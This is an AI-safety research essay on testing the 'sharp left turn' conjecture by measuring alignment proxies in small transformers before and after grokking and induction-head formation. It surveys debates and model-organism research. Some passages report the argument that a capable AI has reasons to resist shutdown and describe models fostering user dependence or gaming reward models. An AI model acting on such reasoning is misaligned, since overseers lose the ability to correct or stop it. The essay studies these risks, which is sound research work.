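# Induction Heads, Fading In-Context Learning and Grokking as Test Beds for Alignment Under Sudden Capability Gain

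## The sharp left turn and what a small experiment on it needs

The sharp left turn is the conjecture that an advanced AI system's capabilities will at some point suddenly generalize to many domains far from its training, and that its alignment will not generalize with them. An aligned system does what its developers intend, even in situations they did not foresee. Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out the conjecture under that name in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

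A direct test would need the dangerous system that the conjecture describes. A test that takes far less compute is to train a small neural network through a known kind of abrupt change and measure, before and after the change, a behaviour that stands in for alignment. The abrupt change is the host transition, and the behaviour is the alignment proxy. Grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training examples, is the familiar host. Other candidates are the formation of induction heads, which are small copying mechanisms inside language models, and the emergence and later fading of in-context learning, the ability to learn from the input.

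### The conjecture and its reasons

Soares guesses that some team will eventually train an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would need no explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans can engineer rockets though evolution never selected them for it. He expects the same leap in capability to show that the system's good behaviour was shallow. His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection optimized apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an individual's genes in later generations, and the apes ate and mated accordingly. Their human descendants became able to reason explicitly about genetic fitness but did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms.

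The asymmetry rests on what Soares calls an attractor well. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, so training keeps pulling a system toward general competence. That competence can serve many different goals, and Soares sees no comparable pull toward the ones developers prefer. He also argues that a capable reasoner with almost any goal has grounds to stay in operation, which works against a trained habit of accepting shutdown. A leap in capability could therefore undo existing good behaviour as well as fail to extend it to new situations. A tiny network can show a rule failing to extend to new situations, but it cannot reason about its own survival, so its results provide no evidence about the incentive argument.

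*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, restates the asymmetry in terms of feedback. Feedback from physics and logic corrects a model's capability errors nearly everywhere, but only the trainers correct errors in its values. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model to start its answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2. Code that depends on those answers will fail, and a smart model can track down the error. Suppose instead that training has left the model with a tendency to make users psychologically dependent on it. No failed calculation exposes that flaw, and the model judges it by the values it already has.

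Two stronger claims often accompany the conjecture, that the gains arrive in all domains at once and that they arrive in a discrete jump. The conjecture can hold without either, though an experiment built around an abrupt transition depends on the jump. Soares also said in advance that some evidence, such as a language model's skill at moral questions, would not change his mind, because he expects systems to improve on alignment measures before the turn. He concedes that this makes the conjecture hard to disconfirm early. A reader's review of his post, *Sharp Left Turn*, stresses that the conjecture concerns specific dynamics that would produce the gap, not merely a difference in generalization. A small experiment can at best examine one such dynamic.

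### The reply

The main opposing view is that alignment generalizes at least as far as capabilities. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that judging is easier than doing. When developers train a language model on human feedback, the reward model that scores its answers is often a small component on top of a much larger network. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can bring it about. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, while uncertainty about how to act is harder to handle. Since human writing also discusses values at length, Millidge concludes that a model mostly learns to understand them through general training.

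Soares could grant much of this, because the humans in his analogy understand genetic fitness well. The dispute is over whether such understanding governs what a system does, and Millidge is less confident about that. He does not claim to know exactly how developers instil values in an agent, and he warns that a system optimizing directly against a reward model may find the reward model's weak points.

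Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, disputes the analogy with human evolution. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, but in most species what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture let people pass some of that learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, Pope estimates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He attributes the human leap to the removal of this bottleneck, and argues that AI training has no bottleneck of that size. He still thinks rapid progress is possible, for example once AIs contribute to AI research, but expects alignment techniques to carry over. He lists eight such techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. The list offers little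 support for cases of abrupt gain, because its advances are improvements that engineers introduce by design, such as better-chosen training budgets and 8-bit arithmetic, and none is an ability that appeared suddenly within a training run.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people stay involved at nearly every step, they can restate their preferences as new options appear. But if an AI generates ideas, selects among them and builds on the results by itself, it keeps changing its own situation, and motives that held up in training may not persist. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

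Evidence from current language models does not settle the matter. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an early negative result for training a model on documents about aligned AI before the final stages of training. The effect appeared near the training distribution but shrank further from it, until aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on realistic tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog essay, more hopefully suggests that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, though not by enough for the higher stakes. Neither isolates a sudden gain in capability and checks alignment before and after it.

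### Model organisms

Model organisms of misalignment are AI models in which researchers deliberately create or discover a failure so that they can study its causes and test remedies. In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, compares them to the mice in which biologists study a disease before they understand it in people. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed such models as a research programme in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* and ordered them by realism. In the least realistic, a model misbehaves because researchers trained or prompted it to. In more realistic ones, the behaviour emerges in a setting that favours it, then in ordinary training, and in the most realistic it emerges even though the developers trained against it. A commenter on the proposal objected that experiments with any such "spoonfeeding" reveal little about what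 models will do without it.

A small transformer falls below even the bottom of that scale, since it cannot deceive anyone. The reason to use one comes from another part of the proposal, which is to demonstrate each component of a feared failure in isolation. The component here is what happens to a trained behaviour when capability jumps. If researchers already know roughly when a network's capability will jump and what changes inside it, they can time their measurements around the jump and repeat the run many times.

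Very simple behaviours can be informative in this role. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, as a stand-in for properties that developers want a model to show at all times. On questions outside mathematics, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training response also began with a sentence stating the policy. When a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes replaced the policy statement, the model boxed 62.5%, which they could not explain. How far a trained rule extends can thus depend on details that look irrelevant, and researchers can vary those details one at a time in a model organism that takes little compute to train.

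### Terms for following a training run

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or other symbols. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. A standard layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately, though some experimental models omit the feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position available to it, then adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there to the current vector. For instance, one head might always read from the preceding token.

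Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine all these computations. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. For a model that predicts the next token, it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This loss is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Many training setups add weight decay, which also shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step. Large weights then persist only if the updates that reduce the loss keep restoring them, so training favours solutions with small weights. A random seed fixes the starting weights and, usually, the order of the examples.

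Researchers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at chosen training steps so they can examine them later. They test the model on held-out data, which was not used in training, to tell whether it has learned a general solution or memorized answers. To find out whether a component matters, they ablate it by removing it or replacing its output with something uninformative, then see which abilities get worse.

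In-context learning uses information in the current input and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while in-weights learning uses associations stored in the weights during training. The two can give different answers. Suppose a symbol always had the label 7 during training, but the current input pairs it with the label 3. If the model answers 3 when the symbol appears again, it is relying on the context, and if it answers 7, it is relying on its weights.

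### The bare experiment

The experimenter picks a task on which a small transformer reliably undergoes an abrupt transition and adds an alignment proxy to the training data, such as a rule that the model must give a fixed refusal whenever a marker token appears. The model has to learn the proxy before the transition, or there is no learned behavior to carry over. The experimenter then trains the model through the transition, saves frequent checkpoints, and measures the capability and the proxy separately at each one. The proxy is scored both on inputs the model could already handle before the transition and on inputs it can handle only with the new ability.

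The proxy may extend to the new inputs, as one would expect from Millidge and Pope. It may hold on the old inputs and fail on the new ones, which is the shallow alignment that Soares describes. It may also collapse on the old inputs, which is closer to breakage.

A collapse by itself proves little, because trained behaviours also erode without a sudden gain in capability. de la Fuente and Conmy started with a 32-billion-parameter model trained for safer conduct using methods from earlier research. They continued training it on harmless data and found that the safer conduct could disappear while capabilities stayed intact. The experiment therefore also needs a control run of the same length in which the host transition comes later or not at all.

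### Four criteria for a host transition

Realism is how closely the training set-up resembles that of a language model. It covers the data (natural text or an artificial task), the architecture (a full transformer or a stripped-down one) and the objective (predicting every next token or only one answer at the end). A host can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another, so each should be judged separately. Unusual training conditions, such as very strong weight decay or thousands of passes over a tiny data set, also make a set-up less realistic. The scale that Hubinger and colleagues proposed instead measures how much steering the misbehaviour needed.

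Understanding the mechanism means knowing which changes inside the network cause the transition. A quantity that moves at the same time as the transition is weak evidence. Ablation gives stronger evidence because it shows that the finished ability depends on a component. It is better still to block the component from forming during training and find that the transition doesn't happen. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), an experiment on small transformers, illustrates the danger of relying on correlation. In one single-layer configuration, a robust attention head of the kind under study formed in 9 of 30 seeds, but the model generalized in only 1. An experimenter who treated the head as a sign of the new ability would have misdated the transition or recorded one that never happened.

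That result also affects how much compute the experiment needs. If only one seed in thirty makes the transition, getting one usable run takes about thirty attempts. The compute for a single run depends on the number of parameters and the length of training, and the design multiplies it. Ten seeds and three proxies, with a control for each run, make sixty runs. For large models this soon becomes prohibitive. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for each organism built on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but a single seed at 70 billion, because of limits on compute. Researchers' time matters too. A host with ready-made measurements takes less of it than one whose internals somebody must first analyze by hand, even if both train in an hour.

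The last criterion is how closely the transition resembles the capability gain in the conjecture, in breadth, novelty and suddenness. Breadth is the range of tasks or input types that improve together. Novelty is the distance between what the model can do afterwards and anything it did in training; success on held-out examples of the same task is a modest form of it. Suddenness is the share of training over which most of the improvement takes place. It depends on the measure chosen, which also complicates the question of whether language models gain abilities abruptly. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports that, in generative models learning to combine concepts, direct interventions on the models' internals drew out an ability that ordinary prompts did not yet reveal. The interventions began to work at about the same training step across random seeds. An experimenter who dates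 a transition from ordinary outputs alone may therefore take the "before" measurement when the ability is already there.

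## Grokking on modular addition, the standard choice

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the delayed generalization known as grokking, in small transformers trained on tables of mathematical operations. Each example was an equation with an arbitrary symbol for each number, so the network had to infer relations such as 8 following 7 from the equations alone.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. The network trained on half of all the equations and fitted them in under 1,000 steps. It generalized very little before 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Much of the later work uses modular addition, which Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call the fruit fly of grokking.

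### How the network adds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a trained network does the addition. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, a feed-forward network of 512 units and about 227,000 parameters in total. It receives two numbers between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and must output their sum modulo 113. For 50 and 70 the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. The researchers trained the transformer on about 3,830 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs (30%) and tested it on the rest.

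The network turns addition into rotation. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it represents the number *a* as a rotation by *ka*/113 of a full turn. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle, and does the same for *b*. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113, the attention heads and the feed-forward network then combine the two angles by the standard identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

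sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This value is 1 for the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then 0 or 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns. It is below 1 for any other answer. The network in the main run adds up these cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the highest score to the answer with the largest total.

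The example of 50 + 70 shows why one frequency is not enough. At frequency 14, 50 corresponds to 22/113 of a turn, since 14 × 50 = 700, which is 22 modulo 113. Likewise, 70 corresponds to 76/113, so the total is 98/113. The correct answer, 7, also lies at 98/113 and scores 1, but the wrong answer 112 lies at 99/113 and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 7 again scores 1, while 112 is nearly half a turn away and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 7 scores 5 and 112 scores about 1.4, though the real network gives each frequency its own weight.

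Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Networks from four other random seeds used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work on an alternative algorithm nicknamed "pizza" and on networks that run several algorithms in parallel. An experimenter who changes the architecture or adds an alignment proxy to the training data should therefore check which algorithm the network has learned.

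### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps, each using the whole training set. Once they knew the key frequencies, they could measure how far the circuit had developed at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, which are quantities computed from a model's internals that change before its behaviour visibly does.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies contribute to the outputs. It falls as the trigonometric circuit improves, even while memorized answers still outweigh the circuit's output on new pairs. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and should survive that removal, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has begun to use the circuit for the training pairs as well.

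| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Test accuracy approaches 100% after around 10,000 steps, during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized solution. By then the circuit has been growing for thousands of steps. A checkpoint from step 9,000 already contains most of the new mechanism, even though test accuracy is still low, so it would be a poor "before" measurement. The end of memorization, near step 1,400, is a safer choice. All five seeds finished memorizing at about that point, but the later phases came at different times, so the experimenter has to find their timing separately for each run.

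The measures rely on key frequencies that are known only at the end of a run. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by computing excluded loss for all 56 distinct frequencies and taking the largest value. Neither version predicts when the jump will come, and both work only for this kind of task.

Researchers understand fairly well why the general circuit eventually replaces memorization when training uses weight decay. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that memorization needs larger weights with every added example, while a general rule does not. With enough data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorization, and weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it. On their account, the network memorizes first only because the rule takes longer to learn. They tested the claim about memorization by training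 networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. To give equally confident answers, these networks needed larger weights as the data grew, whereas networks that had learned the rule did not.

This explanation is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a much simpler model in which a single weak feature determines the label and many others are noise. The model fits the noise quickly and learns the useful feature slowly, which produces the delay even without weight decay. Researchers therefore understand the finished algorithm better than the cause of the delay.

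### Convenience and cost

The plateau is the main reason to use modular addition for a before-and-after experiment. In the run by Nanda and colleagues, about 8,000 steps separate the end of memorization from the start of cleanup, which leaves time to establish an alignment proxy and save many checkpoints. The two sides of the transition are also easy to tell apart, since guessing gives under 1% accuracy and the finished network is almost always right. Because the circuit is known, the experimenter can also remove the key frequencies and see whether the proxy fails along with the addition.

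A control run without regularization is also easy to arrange, since the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. But weight decay may affect the proxy directly, in which case a difference between the runs would not be due to the transition alone.

Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings, and report that such experiments run quickly on a single GPU. Training the smaller network of Nanda and colleagues for 40,000 steps takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter and token. A current GPU can do that in minutes, so an experiment with sixty runs would fit into a day.

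### Distance from language models

The training is very different from a language model's. The network goes through the same 3,830 examples 40,000 times, while a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. There are also only 12,769 possible input pairs, and the network learns from a single answer at the end of each training example.

Grokking also depends on the settings. Pearce and colleagues found that it disappears if the model size, weight decay or amount of data is wrong. In one of the tasks Power and colleagues studied, cutting the training data by one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

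Researchers disagree about how common grokking is outside such tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that on other kinds of data it appears only when researchers make the network's starting weights much larger than usual, though others have reported delayed generalization in language-model pretraining.

The bigger problem for a study of the sharp left turn is how little the network gains. It learns to add the 8,939 pairs missing from its training data, but not to subtract or to add modulo 97. Soares's conjecture concerns abilities that spread to many new domains, and this task has only one, so the proxy has few new situations in which it could fail. If the proxy is a refusal triggered by a marker token, the network can ignore both numbers and refuse correctly on unseen pairs well before it can add them. A rule that depends on the sum,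 such as refusing whenever the answer is above 100, would be a more informative test.

Grokking is more sudden in some runs than in others. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, cleanup takes 4,600 of the 40,000 steps, or about 12%. In the division run, the climb from the first signs of generalization to near-perfect accuracy takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and it looks abrupt mainly because the plot has a logarithmic axis.

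### Losing the ability again

Varma and colleagues predicted from their theory that a network that has grokked can also return to memorizing. If memorizing a small data set requires smaller weights than the rule does, then a network that has learned the rule should abandon it when the data shrinks enough. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 until it generalized perfectly, then continued training it on a small subset of the same pairs. When the subset was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as they had also predicted.

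They put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or about 12% of the total. Just above it, results became erratic. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly generalized only partially by the end, and many others spent millions of passes at middling accuracy. An experimenter who removes arithmetic examples to make room for proxy ones should keep the number of arithmetic pairs well outside this range.

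Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, reported a loss of generalization with no change in the data. They repeated two familiar set-ups but trained for much longer than usual. In one, they trained a three-layer feed-forward network without weight decay to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Its test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and had dropped to around 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The run took about 11 hours on one workstation GPU. The other was a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, with the same dimensions as the network of Nanda and colleagues. Its test accuracy averaged 97% in the generalizing phase and 68% after the collapse. In the checkpoints they analyzed most closely, it fell from 100% to 60%.

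Prakash and Martin describe this as a collapse back to chance, but the accuracies they report are still above chance, which is 10% for the digits and under 1% for the addition. The trigonometric circuit also partly survived. The same frequencies still dominated the collapsed network's outputs, but the largest frequency component in its embedding had shrunk from 22% of the total to 2%.

It is unclear how far the result applies to a standard grokking run. In the digit task, a weight decay of only 0.01 prevented most of the decline. Prakash and Martin do not state the weight decay for the addition run, so a network trained with the strong weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used may avoid the decline. The finding also appears to need independent replication, though Pearce and colleagues had earlier seen a small model without weight decay start to generalize and then return to memorizing.

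The collapse and ungrokking require different precautions. Ungrokking results from a change in the data, and its mechanism is fairly clear. Memorized answers replace a general solution, much as they do when in-context learning fades. An experimenter who trains further on a narrow set of examples after the transition, perhaps to reinforce the proxy, could trigger ungrokking by accident. Keeping the full set of arithmetic examples in every later stage should prevent that. The collapse occurred with more training alone, so the last checkpoint of a very long run is a poor default for the "after" measurement.

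A better choice is a series of checkpoints taken after cleanup, while test accuracy stays near 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, these would fall between step 14,000 and the end at step 40,000. If the proxy weakens later, the experimenter should first check whether the addition has weakened too, because a network that is losing its general solution may lose the proxy for the same reason. If the proxy failed when the ability appeared, the experimenter could also ungrok the network deliberately, shrinking the training data to remove the ability and see whether the proxy recovers.

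## The induction-head phase change in language models

Induction heads form during ordinary training of language models and help with any passage that repeats itself, whereas grokking on modular addition needs unusual training conditions and yields one narrow skill. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked the formation of induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). In models with more than one layer, the heads appeared abruptly, early in training, as the models' ability to learn from their input rose sharply.

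### How the circuit works

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the input. For example, if each word is one token and the input is "Ms Brandt opened the letter, and then Ms", a model with an induction head will give "Brandt" a high probability as the next word, even if that name never appeared in its training data.

Two attention heads in different layers do this together. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information to each position about the word just before it. At "Brandt" it adds that the preceding word was "Ms", and at "opened" it adds that the preceding word was "Brandt". The induction head is in a later layer. At the final "Ms", it compares the current word with all these stored predecessors and puts most of its attention on "Brandt", whose predecessor matches. Researchers call this step prefix matching. The head then copies the identity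 of the word it attends to, which raises the model's score for "Brandt" as the next token.

A single layer is not enough. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can read, and it attends most where the two match best. In the first layer, the key for "Brandt" contains information only about "Brandt", not about the "Ms" before it, so the query from the final "Ms" has nothing to match. An earlier layer must first add that information. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which also needs two layers. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current word and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends one place further on.

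Because the rule works for any pair of words, Olsson and colleagues test for it with a sequence of random tokens repeated once, where knowledge of language doesn't help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's output score. The head's prefix-matching score, which experimenters can compute at every checkpoint, is the average share of its attention that goes to the right token.

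### The jump in the in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues measure learning from the input as a whole with an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. They sometimes write it with the opposite sign. A high score means that predictions improve a lot as the model reads more. The score is in nats, the unit for losses computed with the natural logarithm. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

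The in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats before the change, rose to about 0.4 in a narrow window, and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump where the loss briefly fell faster. Because the loss is an average over many tokens, a skill like arithmetic would barely affect it, so a visible bump suggests a change that affects a large share of ordinary text.

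Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in their main account, but at about 1 to 3 billion in their description of the small models. An experimenter with a small model should plan for the earlier range. The timing is less exact for the larger models, which have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, spaced at doublings of the step count. One checkpoint falls at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next, in most of these models, at about 4.3 billion.

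How sudden the change looks depends on the length of the run. In large models, it comes perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. The small models trained on only about 10 billion tokens, so a window of 2 billion tokens takes up a fifth of the run. That is a larger share than cleanup took in the main grokking run of Nanda and colleagues. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes another small language model, in which the circuit formed over two stages of training, the second ending at step 17,500 of 49,900.

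During the change, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* when the name had already occurred. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The new ability therefore causes new errors, which may disrupt some behaviour that worked before the change.

After the change, the score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, where the score does not measure it. An experimenter can therefore use the score to check whether a model has gone through the change, but not to judge how capable the model is.

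### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

One-layer models never go through the change. They form no induction heads, their in-context learning score stays low and their loss curve has no bump. We would expect this if induction heads cause the rise, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

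*k*ⱼ ← σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that the head learns in training, and the function σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. When the proportion is close to 0, the key at "Brandt" is almost entirely the key of "Ms". The query from the final "Ms" can then match the key at "Brandt" without relying on an earlier layer. With this modification, one-layer models did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than matching models without it. Because the modification can cause the change or make it happen earlier, it could also be used to build control runs.

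The ablations are the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed single heads more than 50,000 times, at checkpoints throughout training. By their measure, almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward networks came from induction heads, from the beginning of the phase change to the end of training. Models with feed-forward networks are harder to judge because removing a head also disrupts what later networks do with its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that ablating a finished model cannot show that the formation of the circuit produced the ability. The smeared-key experiment is therefore still necessary.

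Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

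The researchers ran no ablations on their large models, partly because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size. The evidence for those models is mainly timing and examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random tokens also performed more abstract tasks. One matched words across English, French and German. Another handled lines that each paired, say, a month with an animal and ended in a number assigned to that type of pair. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. These examples make a broader role for such heads plausible, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

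The timing may also be explained by models learning at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. Larger models have more heads and so more room for such mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once. All models in a series saw the same text in the same order, except in a repetition on a data set of books, which produced the same change. The experiments therefore cover differences between architectures thoroughly but provide little evidence about differences between random seeds.

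### Do induction heads carry few-shot learning?

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly than Olsson and colleagues do, to mean few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and the model must complete a new one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads are responsible for this ability in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

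Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they first recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate the task, and inserted the recorded output of one head at a time. A head scores highly if this raises the probability of the correct answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had introduced the method and found that some of the most important heads in the model GPT-J did not behave as induction heads on repeated random tokens.

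Few heads score near the top as both induction heads and function-vector heads, but the two scores correlate, so removing induction heads also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. With this control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

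By contrast, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank with size. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure. Some conflict remains, because in models below 160 million parameters neither removal affected the score much more than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues found the strongest effect in small models without feed-forward networks, and they did not spare any heads, so the two results are not directly comparable.

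Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models of the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them had started out as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a step toward the more powerful function-vector mechanism.

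Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this dependence in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by suppressing induction during training. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they ignored the loss on tokens that completed a pair already seen in the text, where copying would have helped. These made up 31.7% of the tokens. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly in 93.7% of cases and the modified model in 13.3%. A third model, for which they ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5%, so the drop in copying was not simply due to less training signal.

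The modified model had no sudden phase change. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. It still developed function-vector heads and learned few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt shared its answer with the question, so that copying could not help, the modified model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time.

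These results count against the view that the induction phase change enables in-context learning in general. They do not rule out a smaller role, because the suppression was incomplete, both models were still weak at many of the tasks, and the main comparison used one seed per condition, with two further seeds run on different hardware. Şahin and colleagues also found that the ordinary model's in-context learning score did not jump on tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden change is thus mostly the model learning to copy, while the broader few-shot ability grows more gradually. This makes the transition narrower and less like the sharp left turn.

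### Predicting when the heads emerge

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine the timing. They are the batch size *B*, which is the number of text sequences per training step, and the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of steps before induction heads emerge is approximately

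*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Multiplying *U* by *B* × *C* gives the number of training tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the heads should start to form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, they should start to form after about 780 steps, or 410 million tokens. With larger batches, the change therefore happens after fewer steps but more tokens.

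The predictions correlated closely with the observed points (*r* = 0.986) in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations of settings with three seeds each and found little variation in timing. Such predictable timing is a considerable advantage for a before-and-after experiment, since few runs would be wasted.

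The equation still needs to be checked in each new set-up. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on sequences of 8,192 tokens, with about a million tokens per step. For these settings, the equation predicts that the change starts at about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the 1 to 3 billion they report. However, sequences of that length are outside the range that Aoyama and colleagues tested, and Olsson and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change. The equation also predicts only when the prefix-matching curve first bends, not the whole window of the change.

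Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text and varied two properties, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same sequence. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed at every reliability they tested from 0.3 upwards. When reliability was only 0.1, the heads never formed, however common repeats were, evidently because copying was right too rarely to be worth learning.

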